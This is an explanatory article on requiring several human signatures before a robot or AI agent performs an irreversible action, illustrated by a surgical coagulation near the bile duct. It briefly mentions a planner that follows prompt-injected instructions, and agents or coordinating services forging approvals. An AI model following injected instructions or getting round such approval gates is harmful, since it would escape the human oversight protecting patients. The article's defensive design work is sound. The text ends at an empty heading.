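# Requiring several operators to approve a dangerous robot action, and recording their signatures

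## Quorum approval and the surgical example

Quorum approval is a safety rule that lets a machine carry out a dangerous action only after a minimum number of named people have agreed to it. Engineers write the rule as M-of-N, meaning that at least M of the N people with the right to approve must do so. In the cryptographic form, each approver signs a description of the action with a private digital key, a component outside the robot's planning software checks the signatures, and a log stores them.

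For example, the planning software of a robot removing a gallbladder might propose to seal a bleeding vessel with heat (coagulate it) a few millimetres from the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Heat that reaches the duct can make it leak or scar it shut. Three people are authorised to approve the step: the operating surgeon, the assisting surgeon and a supervisor who watches on a second screen. The generator that powers the instrument delivers no energy until two of them have signed.

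This scene is an illustration. The published accounts of surgical robots cited below describe a single surgeon or operator who starts, supervises or stops the machine, and none describes such a quorum.

### The instrument and its hazards

An electrosurgical unit consists of a generator and a handpiece with one or more electrodes. It sends alternating current through the tissue, and the tissue's resistance turns the current into heat. The unit operates at 100 kilohertz to 5 megahertz and 200 to 10,000 volts (Cordero, 2015, *Electrosurgical units*). The surgeon can cut tissue or stop bleeding by changing the waveform.

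In a monopolar circuit, the current leaves a small metal tip, crosses the patient's body and returns to the generator through a large pad on the skin. The tip burns because it concentrates the current on a small spot, while the pad spreads it over a wide area. *Electrosurgical unit*, a review of injuries and Italian law, advises staff to place the pad on dry skin over a large muscle, fairly close to the operating field, because current that strays from the return path can burn the patient elsewhere. In a bipolar circuit, the two tips of a forceps are the electrodes, and current passes only through the tissue between them.

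Surgeons often call all of this "electrocautery", but strictly that word means using current to heat a wire or metal tip, which then touches the tissue without any current entering the patient. *Rare case-series of electrocautery burn following off-pump coronary artery bypass grafting* traces the principle to the heated stones of Egyptian papyri, then uses "electrocautery" for burns from a high-frequency circuit. *Improving Voice Outcomes After Thyroid Surgery* applies the word to current that crosses the patient to a return pad, and *Bigger Is Not Always Better*, a study of tissue injury in pigs, uses both names for one technique. A hot tip burns what lies at or next to it, whereas a monopolar current can also burn at the pad or through another metal instrument. If an action request (the structured description of one proposed action) contained only the words "cautery on", the approvers would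 have to guess which set of risks they were accepting.

Heat also spreads sideways. For monopolar work at 15 watts near the nerve that controls the voice, *Improving Voice Outcomes After Thyroid Surgery* reports a safe distance of 5 millimetres and a cooling time of one second. The review also cites an animal study that found a safe distance of 3 millimetres for bipolar work at 30 watts, again with one second of cooling. These figures can't be assumed to hold for a bile duct, but they show that a request near any delicate structure has to state the mode, power, distance and duration. *Bigger Is Not Always Better* reports that settings vary widely between and within specialties, and often rest on tradition.

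*Implementation of an Electrosurgical Checklist in a Podiatry Unit* attributes injuries to human error, faulty devices, and current that passes directly or indirectly into other conductive objects. The true injury rate is unknown, and hospitals have probably under-reported these injuries. The paper gives an estimate that about two-thirds of thermal injuries may go unnoticed during the procedure. Seeing nothing wrong on the screen is therefore only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and a record of the settings may matter days later.

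The surgeon normally activates the instrument with a switch on the handpiece or a foot pedal. One person looks, decides and presses within a second or so, and may do this many times in an operation, so some designs have the operators approve limits in advance instead of approving each press.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

A separate approval step only makes sense once the robot can start the current, rather than the surgeon's foot. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the 0-to-5 scale of robot autonomy that Yang and colleagues published in 2017. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scale, starting at 1, to sort 49 robots that the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, using the agency's records for 2015 to 2023.

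| Level | Name | Division of work | Robots counted by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | A human does everything | Outside their scale |
| 1 | Robot assistance | A human keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | A human hands specific tasks to the robot | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | A human selects a strategy and the robot performs it | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes decisions under human supervision | 0 |
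| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no human supervision | 0 |

The da Vinci system, on which a surgeon at a console controls every movement, belongs at level 1. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3. It plans how to shape a bone for the individual patient, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches.

*Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) rates autonomous bone milling at level 4, and Jacobs writes that robot-assisted surgery as a whole has reached that level. Their disagreement with Lee and colleagues is mostly about labels, since everyone agrees that the surgeon validates a plan and the robot then removes the bone. Gumbs and colleagues emphasize that a machine does the cutting, while the FDA review emphasizes that the surgeon chooses the plan. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) used an older four-step scale (direct control, shared control, supervised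 autonomy, full autonomy) and classed the bone-milling robot ROBODOC as supervised autonomy, which is perhaps the plainest description.

A single autonomy level doesn't show who selects the robot's action, which is what matters for approval. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 instead describes autonomy through four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Quorum approval concerns selection, so people would still choose the plan even if a robot generated and executed it alone. Selection by one person, which is a 1-of-1 quorum without the signature in the notation above, is already normal, since the level 2 and level 3 robots in Lee and colleagues' review require the surgeon to decide which automated actions or strategies to run.

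### What autonomous surgery had achieved by October 2026

A few robots already alter patients' tissue without anyone holding the tool. Gumbs and colleagues explain that in laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Bone milling and radiosurgery, which aims focused radiation at a target in the brain, work the same way. Yip and Das point out that orthopaedics was among the first fields to automate because bone does not deform, so a plan drawn from an earlier scan still fits during the operation. A gallbladder is harder to plan for because it bends, slips and bleeds.

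Robots that use machine learning to generate their movements have stayed in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reported no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) described hospital practice as its title states.

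The laboratory work has moved from rubber to dead tissue to living animals. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes how a research version of the da Vinci robot cut rubber tumours out of silicone pads in 2016, and how later robots made incisions in pig tongues, pig livers and model kidneys. Only three of the earlier studies removed a whole tumour.

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in autonomous gallbladder surgery, the operation in the example. The robot was trained to use a high-level planner that issues instructions in ordinary language and a lower-level policy that turns them into movement. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human intervention. Jacobs cites an autonomous gallbladder removal as a sign of how far surgery has come, but the organs were outside any living body, and the robot did only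 one phase of the operation. The Independent counted 17 tasks in that phase, including placing clips and cutting with scissors. Dead organs do not bleed, so the robot could not have faced the decision in the bile-duct example, which is whether to burn near the duct to stop bleeding.

Living animals are a harder test. According to the same newspaper, an earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, had operated on a live pig, with specially marked tissue and a rigid plan. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reported two gallbladder removals in live pigs, but a senior surgeon controlled the humanoids from a console, so they belong near the bottom of the autonomy scale. *EndoRSI* (October 2026) tested autonomous policies for steering an endoscope from end to end through six discarded pig windpipes.

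*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the surgical example. The team fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on those recordings and let it control two robot arms on four other live rabbits, with the electrosurgical unit connected. The policy completed three of the four operations. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the run at hand-over, before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. Yee and colleagues believe this was the first time a learned policy had activated an electrosurgical instrument in a living animal.

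The cutting instrument could be energized only if the policy's activation signal exceeded a threshold in two consecutive requests, the instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator interlock permitted the current. In the logs of the three completed runs, the jaws were closed in all 108 samples taken while the current flowed. In tests on unseen recordings before the operations, the policy wrongly signaled for energy at a rate of 0.019 and missed needed activations at a rate of 0.032.

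This is a small trial, with one run per animal on a single day. The surgeon still made an important choice, telling the policy by keypress which phase of the operation it was in, because the automatic phase detector agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 percent of control steps. Each run took between 14.7 and 34.2 seconds from hand-over to the finished cut, with current flowing for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds. If the operator interlock became a 2-of-3 quorum, two people would have to read and sign before the run began or within that time.

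### Hashes, keys and M-of-N

This kind of signing uses two standard tools of computer security. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). The same file always gives the same string. If someone changes the power in an action request from 15 watts to 30, the new string looks unrelated to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different requests with the same string. The hash of the action request, called its action digest, can therefore stand in for the whole request.

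The other tool is a pair of keys. The private key is a large secret number that one approver holds, for instance on a smart card. The approver can share the matching public key with anyone, because computing the private key from it is infeasible. To sign, the approver's device combines the private key with the action digest and produces a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact digest. If someone attaches a signature for 15 watts to a request for 30 watts, the check fails.

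Write $d = H(r)$ for the digest of request $r$, and let $V_i(d)$ equal 1 if approver $i$ has supplied a valid signature on $d$, and 0 otherwise. The quorum rule is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(d) \ge M.$$

The sum runs over people, so a surgeon who signs twice counts once. Any $M$ approvers can release the action, and any $N-M+1$ can block it by declining to sign. Under a 2-of-3 rule, nobody can fire the instrument alone, and one approver can be absent without stopping the operation. A 3-of-3 rule gives every approver a veto and means one absence halts the operation, while a 1-of-3 rule lets any approver act alone. The log described at the start uses the same hash function to link each entry to the previous one.

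### People, AI models and robots

Engineers also use the term quorum for votes among machines. A developer can run several AI models over the same proposed action and let it proceed if enough of them agree. This is fast, but models with similar training data may share a mistake, and no model can be held accountable for the outcome. Robots in a fleet can vote too, usually to agree on a fact such as the position of an obstacle. If faulty machines may send arbitrary and conflicting messages, the standard protocols need at least $3f+1$ machines to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, so tolerating one faulty robot takes at least four robots. That minimum follows from the assumption about faults, whereas M, the number of approvals required in a human quorum, is a policy choice about risk and staffing. Investigators can also question each human voter afterwards.

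Automatic checks can still run before the human vote. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Or (2026), the founder and chief executive of STATE16, reviews methods for deciding whether a robot's proposed action may go ahead. Or mainly argues that a model's confidence in an action does not show that the action is safe. In Or's warehouse example, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, but a blocked view leaves it only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. Software can compare the two distances and refuse the action. In Or's scheme, it may also modify the action, switch to a fallback or escalate to a human. In the operating room, a similar check could reject a request above the permitted power before anyone read it. The approvers would still decide whether to burn tissue that close to the bile duct at all.

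## The case for requiring several signatures

Supporters of quorum approval argue that no single person and no software should be able to start an action that can't be undone. A surgeon with sole control of the generator might mistake the bile duct for a vessel or act under threat, or someone else might use the surgeon's smart card and code. The planner might misread the image or follow instructions an attacker planted in its input (a prompt injection). Under a 2-of-3 rule, the instrument stays off in each case, because one mistaken, coerced or impersonated approver provides only one signature, and the planner, which holds no approver's key, provides none.

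Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, makes this argument for AI agents that can take irreversible actions. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Schrock adds that the rule can make organisations willing to give agents more authority, because neither a compromised agent nor one compromised approver can act alone.

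In another Internet-Draft, *counter-sign*, Kumaresan (2026) observes that approval is often a button in a chat tool or a flag on one vendor's platform, and that in many designs the service requesting approval could also fabricate it. If each approver signs with a key that the service doesn't hold, the service can delay or lose a request but can't approve it.

The argument also relies on wrong approvals doing more harm than wrong refusals. A wrong refusal usually delays the action, and the approvers can try again, whereas a wrong approval can cause irreversible harm, such as a burned bile duct. The difference in harm is smaller in surgery than in banking, because the patient may bleed while the team waits.

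### Precedents in nuclear weapons and internet security

The best-known precedent is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The United States military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong step. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule applies to the crews who carry out a launch order, but the president alone decides whether to launch. It is therefore a better precedent for requiring two people to carry out an action than for requiring several people to share the decision.

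The root key ceremony of DNSSEC is closer to the cryptographic version. DNSSEC lets a computer check that nobody has altered an answer from the system that turns internet names into numeric addresses. Every check depends on one private key, which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) keeps in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet to use the key, following a script on camera. The hardware will sign only if at least three of a site's seven volunteer "crypto officers" take part with their smart cards. The cards unlock a shared key, so the volunteers do not personally sign the data. The organisers also schedule the ceremony well in advance, so it is a poor guide to decisions that must be made within seconds.

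### Preparing the coagulation request

Suppose the planner proposes to seal the vessel near the bile duct. It first fills in an action request like the one below, whose values are illustrative.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot and tool | Robot 4, bipolar forceps |
| Patient and operation | Hospital case number |
| Setting | Coagulate at 15 watts for at most 2 seconds |
| Place | Vessel marked in a stored camera image, at least 4 millimetres from the duct |
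| Policy | 2-of-3, version 7 |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after creation |
| Request number | A random number that no other request uses |

If the request omits a field, someone can change that detail after the approvers have signed. *OT Actuation Finality* (2026), an Internet-Draft on industrial control, includes the device, the control point, the value, the mode and the zone in the digest. Under its rules, a work permit can support a decision but can't authorise a particular command, because it covers a whole class of work. The draft also notes that a login to a robot's command channel isn't tied to any particular position of the arm. The coagulation request needs the "place" field for the same reason.

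The software then has to turn the request into bytes, which it can do in many ways. One program might write `{"watts":15,"mode":"bipolar"}` and another `{"mode": "bipolar", "watts": 15.0}`. The two mean the same thing but have different hashes, so a signature on one would fail against the other. A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) sorts the field names, fixes the number format and strips optional spaces, so both versions become `{"mode":"bipolar","watts":15}`. Schrock uses this scheme, and so does Fernandez (2026) in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, a preprint about who may restart an AI agent after it has halted.

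Before hashing those bytes to get the action digest, the software puts a fixed label in front of them, so that

$$d = H(\text{label} \,\|\, \text{enc}(r)),$$

where $\text{enc}(r)$ is the canonical encoding of request $r$ and $\|$ means joining two strings. The label names the kind of document, for example "robot action request, version 1". Without it, an attacker might present a signature that the surgeon gave for some other purpose, such as logging in, as an approval. Kumaresan requires such labels, and so do Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, a preprint on authorising the actions of robots whose planners are language models.

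Each approver's device should receive the full request, compute the digest itself and show the fields in plain words. An approver can't judge a burn from a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters, and if the device accepted a digest computed on the planner's computer, the surgeon might read "15 watts" and sign for 30. Schrock warns that a malicious coordinating service could show approvers different versions of an action while every signature remained valid. The draft therefore recommends that the checking software flag differences between what the approvers signed, though this would not catch false information shown to all of them.

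The approver then unlocks the key and signs. EP-QUORUM uses WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, for this step, and the private key stays on the approver's own device. A gloved surgeon can't give a fingerprint, so an operating theatre would need some sterile way to confirm who is signing. In Schrock's companion draft, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), the signature covers the action, a reference to the policy, an identifier shared by all approvals of this action, a number used only for this signature, the system meant to accept the signature, and the period in which it is valid.

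### Collecting and checking the signatures

A coordinating service gathers the approvals. In EP-QUORUM, it checks each one on arrival and rejects any that comes from the wrong person, concerns the wrong action or arrives too late. The approval gate then repeats every check on the full set, so that the result does not depend on trusting the service. In the surgical example, the gate would be a separate small computer between the planner and the generator.

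The gate must get the list of permitted approvers and the required number of approvals from a source other than the planner. Schrock requires the party that relies on the approvals to get this policy from an authenticated source outside the submitted bundle. Every signature also covers a hash of the policy, so approvals collected under version 7 don't count under version 8. In *counter-sign*, by contrast, the agent's signed request lists the approvers, their keys and the required number. The draft's four steps for deciding the outcome don't compare that number with a separate policy. An attacker who took over the planner could then request one approval where the hospital requires two. A robot builder who adopted *counter-sign* would have to add the comparison.

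The gate then checks the signer's role. If a hospital pharmacist signs with a registered key but isn't on the roster for electrosurgery, the gate rejects the signature even though it is valid. Schrock also excludes whoever initiated the action. If the surgeon, rather than the planner, had proposed the burn, the other two approvers would both have to sign.

An approver can also sign a refusal, which the drafts treat differently. In *counter-sign*, a single refusal permanently ends the request, however many approvals have arrived. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one approver can therefore block an action by signing a refusal, while it would take two to block it by staying silent. In EP-QUORUM, the approver cannot reverse a refusal, and it stays on record as evidence that the relying party can weigh against the approvals. For the bile duct example, the stricter *counter-sign* rule seems better, because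 a supervisor who refuses may have seen the duct between the forceps' jaws, and the team can submit a new request if the supervisor was wrong.

An expiry time limits how long a partly signed approval remains usable. EP-QUORUM allows 900 seconds between the first signature and any later one unless the policy sets another limit. Fernandez's verifier accepted records up to 300 seconds old, and in tests with shifted clocks it accepted a 299-second offset and rejected a 301-second one. Both limits would be far too long near a bleeding vessel, where the view can change within seconds. Schrock cautions that the times in the signatures are only claims by the signers' side, so the gate has to check expiry against its own clock.

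A time limit doesn't stop someone from reusing an approval before it expires. Fernandez submitted one valid record 1,000 times within the permitted 300 seconds. With only the time check, the verifier accepted all 1,000. Once it kept a list of used identifiers, it accepted the first and rejected the other 999. In the operating theatre, without that list, an attacker or a program stuck in a loop could turn permission for a two-second burn into many burns at the same spot.

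The record of used authorisations has to survive a restart. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if a crash returns it to an earlier state, an old authorisation can become valid again, and they propose stable storage or a counter that can only go up. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026), which has operators countersign certain role changes among robots in a swarm, leaves signature replay to future work, although its evaluation used real Ed25519 signatures.

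### Releasing the current

Even when everyone signs in time, the situation may have changed since the first approver looked. The patient may have breathed, the vessel may have slipped, or a nurse may have changed the instrument. The gate therefore checks the robot again just before release. The forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, by the developer of RLSOK, an open-source authorisation layer for robots, describes how a program can keep running after someone has revoked its approval or changed the controller's configuration. RLSOK compares the approved software release, robot, configuration and authorisation with the current ones immediately before it sends a command.

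For the coagulation request, the gate would confirm that the bipolar forceps are still attached, their tips are still at the marked vessel and the duct is still at least 4 millimetres away. Yee and colleagues used a check of this kind in their rabbit trial, requiring the jaws to be closed before current could flow. Chepuri and Srivastava include a summary of the robot's state in the digest that their approvers sign. If that summary recorded the exact position of a moving organ, each breath would cancel the approval. Signing limits, such as a minimum distance, works better because the gate can compare them with a new measurement.

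The gate should mark the request number as used before it enables the generator. If it crashes between the two steps, the team loses an approval and has to sign again. In the reverse order, a crash could leave a burn with no record that the gate allowed it, and the same approval would work a second time. Two copies of a request arriving together create a similar risk, because both might pass the check before either is marked as used. Fernandez's software puts a lock around this step. In a test of the lock, 16 simultaneous processes handled 800 records correctly, but each record had a different identifier, so the test didn't cover two copies of the same record arriving together.

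In every other case, the gate refuses the request. No current flows if a field is missing, the policy is unknown or there are too few signatures. Kumaresan forbids any request that needs more than one approver from defaulting to "approve" when time runs out, and requires a signed record of the timeout. Chepuri and Srivastava add that the controller must not run the planner's raw command merely because the authorisation software has crashed. The gate therefore has to sit on the only path to the actuator. For the generator, this could mean a relay that opens whenever the gate loses power.

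For most robots, refusing an unapproved action is safe because stopping is safe. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest pre-authorising a few emergency actions, including stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a safe position and calling for help. None of these actions would close a bleeding vessel, so a surgical system would also need an emergency override or a surgeon ready with an ordinary instrument.

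### Counting approvers

The checks can be combined into one acceptance rule. Let $S$ be the set of approvals that the gate has received, each a pair $(i, \sigma)$ of a named approver and a signature. Let $R$ be the roster of people who may approve this action, without its initiator, and let $pk_i$ be the public key that the hospital's directory lists for approver $i$. The people who have validly approved digest $d$ are

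$$A(d) = \{\, i \in R : \text{some } (i,\sigma) \in S \text{ has } \mathrm{Verify}(pk_i, d, \sigma) = 1 \,\}.$$

The gate releases the action only if

$$|A(d)| \ge M \quad\text{and}\quad t \le t_{\text{exp}} \quad\text{and}\quad n \notin U \quad\text{and}\quad F(x) = 1.$$

Here $|A(d)|$ is the number of people in the set, $t$ is the time on the gate's clock and $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the expiry time. The request number is $n$, and $U$ is the set of numbers already used. $F(x)$ equals 1 if the robot's current state $x$ is within the approved limits. The directory must also give different people different keys.

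A careless programmer might count the valid signatures in $S$ instead. If the operating surgeon then signed twice, the count would reach 2 and the instrument would fire, whereas the correct rule gives $|A(d)| = 1$. Deleting identical signatures would not fix the careless count. Standard software for Ed25519, the signature scheme that most of these designs use, returns the same signature each time it signs the same message, but someone who holds the private key can deliberately produce many different valid signatures for that message.

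Fernandez tested this case with a threshold of two. The verifier rejected all 1,000 records in which one key appeared twice and all 1,000 in which a forged signature accompanied a genuine one. These results confirm that the duplicate check works, but because the rule is deterministic, repeating the test 1,000 times adds little evidence beyond the first trial.

One key might also appear in the directory under two names, by mistake or deliberately. A check on names alone would then count one person as two. EP-QUORUM also compares the keys and rejects the set if two match, and the formula gets the same result by requiring different keys in the directory. Neither check catches a person who has registered twice with separate devices. Schrock acknowledges this and leaves it to enrolment, where the hospital has to verify each approver's identity before entering the key.

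EP-QUORUM is stricter than the formula about invalid signatures. The formula ignores them, but in EP-QUORUM a single one in the final set makes the whole quorum fail, even if enough valid ones remain. An earlier test on arrival is supposed to keep invalid signatures out. Ignoring them seems preferable in an operating theatre, because a corrupted message from the third approver then can't hold up two valid approvals.

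Some policies also need approvals in a fixed order. A hospital might want the assistant to confirm the anatomy before the surgeon authorises the burn. In EP-QUORUM revisions before September 2026, each approver in a sequence signed a hash of the text that the previous approver was going to sign. Schrock later recognised that someone could prepare all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. In the current revision, each approver signs a hash of the previous approval, including its signature, so the earlier signature must already exist, though this doesn't prove that the later approver read the earlier approval.

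*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an AI agent's work, also links one person's approval to the next. The second person's signed token contains the identifier of the first person's token. That identifier can exist before the first person signs, so the link has the same weakness as the older EP-QUORUM chain. Each token also contains its own description of what the person authorised, so a gate would have to check that the two descriptions match.

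### Separate signatures or a threshold signature

All of this assumes that each approver produces a separate signature. A threshold signature scheme instead enforces the quorum cryptographically. The approvers hold shares of one private key, and any $M$ of them can jointly produce one signature that passes ordinary verification against one public key.

Ed25519 belongs to the Schnorr family of signatures, for which this works well. A single signer with private key $s$ picks a fresh secret number $k$, publishes a value derived from $k$, and computes $z = k + cs$, where $c$ is a hash of the published value, the public key and the message. The signature consists of the published value and $z$.

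For a 2-of-3 scheme, the setup process hides $s$ in a straight line, $f(x) = s + ax$, with a random slope $a$ and all arithmetic modulo a large prime number. The three approvers receive $s_1 = f(1)$, $s_2 = f(2)$ and $s_3 = f(3)$. One point on a line with unknown slope reveals nothing about where the line starts, but any two points fix it. For approvers 1 and 2,

$$2s_1 - s_2 = 2(s + a) - (s + 2a) = s.$$

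FROST, the best-known scheme of this kind, never puts $s$ back together. Approver 1 computes $z_1 = k_1 + 2cs_1$ and approver 2 computes $z_2 = k_2 - cs_2$, each with a secret number of their own. The sum is

$$z_1 + z_2 = (k_1 + k_2) + c(2s_1 - s_2) = k + cs,$$

with $k = k_1 + k_2$. This has exactly the form of a signature by one person who held the whole key. (The full scheme builds $k_1$ and $k_2$ in a more elaborate way, to block attacks that use several signing sessions at once.)

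FROST saves little space. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, so a 2-of-3 approval needs 128 bytes with separate signatures and 64 with FROST. Separate signatures also take longer to check. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes a system in which several publishers must sign a software package before a robot installs it. In a test on a batch of 1,000 packages, checking three signatures per package took 2.46 times as long as checking one. The difference could matter to a service that checks millions of signatures, but a computer verifies a single one in a fraction of a millisecond. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for supervisors to respond to take longer than the computation.

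The two approaches differ more in setup. With separate signatures, each approver creates a key alone, and the hospital adds the public half to its directory. If an assistant goes off shift, the hospital removes one name and adds another. FROST needs either a joint procedure to create the shares or a dealer who briefly knows the whole key and could misuse it alone. Changing the team requires new shares. The approvers' devices also have to exchange messages to sign, whereas separate signers need no contact with each other. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* uses a plain list of signatures for these reasons, and concludes that the deployments it considers do not yet justify the interactive protocol.

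FROST protects approvers' privacy better than separate signatures do, because an outsider sees one signature and one public key and can't tell which two of the three approvers took part. With separate signatures, Kumaresan notes, anyone who holds the receipts learns who approved, what they approved and when. A hospital can limit this disclosure by using staff codes in the log and keeping the list of names elsewhere.

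This privacy is a drawback when the log must identify who approved a burn. The coordinating computer can record who took part in a FROST signature, but an investigator would have to trust that record, because any pair could have produced the signature. Schrock forbids implementers from describing the combination of secret shares as EP-QUORUM approval, since it proves only that enough shares were combined. As with the smart cards in the DNSSEC ceremony, the result doesn't show that a particular person examined the action.

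Threshold signatures still have two advantages. A gate can't count one share twice by mistake, because one share can't produce a valid signature. And a device whose firmware accepts only one key can enforce a quorum without modification. A designer can also combine the methods, so that the log keeps each approver's own signature and the device checks a joint one. Separate signatures are the better default for a surgical team that changes between operations and may have to explain a burn afterwards.

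### Four designs and their standing

As of October 2026, the four designs that specify M-of-N human approval in the most detail were all proposals, and only AuthGuard-R was designed for robots.

| Design | Intended use | Handling of a refusal | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-QUORUM (Schrock) | High-risk actions by AI agents | Final for that approver; the relying party weighs it | Individual Internet-Draft, fifth version (numbered 04), 6 September 2026 |
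| counter-sign (Kumaresan) | High-risk actions by AI agents | One refusal ends the request | Individual Internet-Draft, first version (numbered 00), 21 July 2026 |
| Multi-principal Accountability Proof Block (Fernandez) | Restarting a halted AI agent | All signers endorse one shared decision, which may be a denial | Single-author preprint with software tests |
| AuthGuard-R (Chepuri and Srivastava) | Robots with language-model planners | No separate rule; without enough approvals, the gate asks for more | Preprint with a software prototype |

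An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it, and an individual draft has no endorsement from the IETF. EP-QUORUM is the most complete of the four on the checks described above. Its core test suite has two cases that a correct verifier must accept and nine that it must reject, including one key used under two names and an approver outside the roster. Verifiers in three programming languages share the test cases, but one team wrote all three verifiers, and Schrock describes their agreement as a consistency check rather than independent confirmation. Schrock does not claim a formal proof for the new method of linking approvals in order.

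*counter-sign* is simpler and clearer about the coordinating service, which it treats as the main threat. Kumaresan's revision history shows that a compromised service could forge receipts in version 0.1 of the protocol, so version 0.2 rejects all version 0.1 receipts. The draft also requires each link between a person and a signing key to be certified with an organisation-wide key that is separate from the service's key, so an attacker who controls the service can't register a false approver.

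In the Accountability Proof Block, the system records why the agent halted, a person adds a decision with a reason, and the signature covers both. The multi-principal version requires valid signatures from at least $k$ distinct people, all on identical text. Fernandez proves that an attacker with fewer than $k$ keys can't produce a valid block without forging Ed25519 signatures. The multi-principal definition requires the check for reuse but omits the time limit that applies to single signatures. A robot builder would want to restore that limit, since an unused approval could otherwise remain valid after the anatomy had changed.

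AuthGuard-R comes closest to the surgical case. Its gate approves robot actions under a signed description of the task and can require more approvals for riskier actions. Approvers sign a digest of the task's identifier, the action, a summary of the robot's state, an expiry time and a counter. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that, if the threshold signature is secure and freshness is checked correctly, an attacker with fewer than the required number of key shares has only a negligible chance of getting a high-risk action approved. Their design also permits individual signatures, and its log records who approved. With a threshold signature, readers of the log would have to trust the gate for those names, for the reason given above.

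The only experimental support for this part of AuthGuard-R is one test, in which the prototype blocked a hand-made attempt to act without the required approvals. The preprint leaves trials in a simulator or with a robot's control software to future work. Like the proofs, the test checked whether the gate enforces the rule when some keys are missing. It did not involve human supervisors deciding whether a proposed action was a good idea.

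## The case for a hash-chained record

Signed approvals are also useful after the operation. When a bile duct injury is discovered, the patient's family, a regulator or the robot's manufacturer may want to know who approved the burn, at what power, and whether anyone objected. On this view, the lasting benefit of a quorum is a record that outsiders can check without trusting the hospital.

Craig Merry designs and maintains RCAN, a protocol for identifying robots and recording their commands. RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026) makes this argument for robots in general, stating that investigators often can't establish which command a robot received or who authorised it, because the evidence is in several proprietary logs or doesn't exist. In *Controlling Robots using Artificial Intelligence and a Consortium Blockchain*, Lopes, Alexandre and Pereira (2019) worried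 instead that a person could alter the logs to blame a robot for something it hadn't done.

The argument supports signing and logging more directly than it supports a quorum, since a single surgeon who signs every burn also leaves a record that others can check. Requiring two signatures makes the record harder to fake, because a forger then needs two private keys, and gives investigators a second person to question.

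### What each entry contains

The gate writes one entry for each event, so a single burn produces several entries. Each entry omits the fields that don't apply to it.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Position | 1, 2, 3 and so on, without gaps |
| Event | Request, approval, refusal, expiry, release, result or emergency override |
| Action digest | The hash that the approvers signed |
| Approver | Name or staff code, public key and signature |
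| Decision | Approve or refuse, with any reason given |
| Policy | 2-of-3, version 7 |
| Time | The gate's clock, plus the device's own clock for measurements |
| Release | The gate's decision and the approvals it counted |
| Result | The power and duration that the generator measured |

A log of only approvals would omit the most informative cases. If the supervisor refused a burn and the team then used the emergency override (a recorded procedure that lets fewer people act when delay would do harm), an investigator needs to see both events. A series of expired requests might show that the approvers were too busy to read them. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate therefore records rejections as well as acceptances, with a code for the reason. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks AI agents' actions and logs every decision and authentication attempt, including failures.

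Separate entries for the request, the release and the result help investigators locate a fault. If two surgeons approved 15 watts and the generator delivered 30, for instance, the entries would show that the fault arose after the approvals. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose this separation in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, for laboratories where software plans and runs the experiments. Their event log would distinguish between bad proposals, actions that the safety software blocked, and device failures. They have an initial version of the control software but haven't yet validated the whole system on hardware.

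*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* adds the observation that prompted the request, signed with the sensor's own key, so a robot can't justify a change of role by inventing a low battery reading. In the surgical case, the camera could sign the image in which the planner marked the vessel. The signature would show which camera produced the image, but not whether the image was accurate or recent. In the same paper, the auditor works out the type of each role change again from the signed facts. An auditor of the surgical log should likewise recount the approvals instead of relying on the gate's "release" field.

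### Linking the entries

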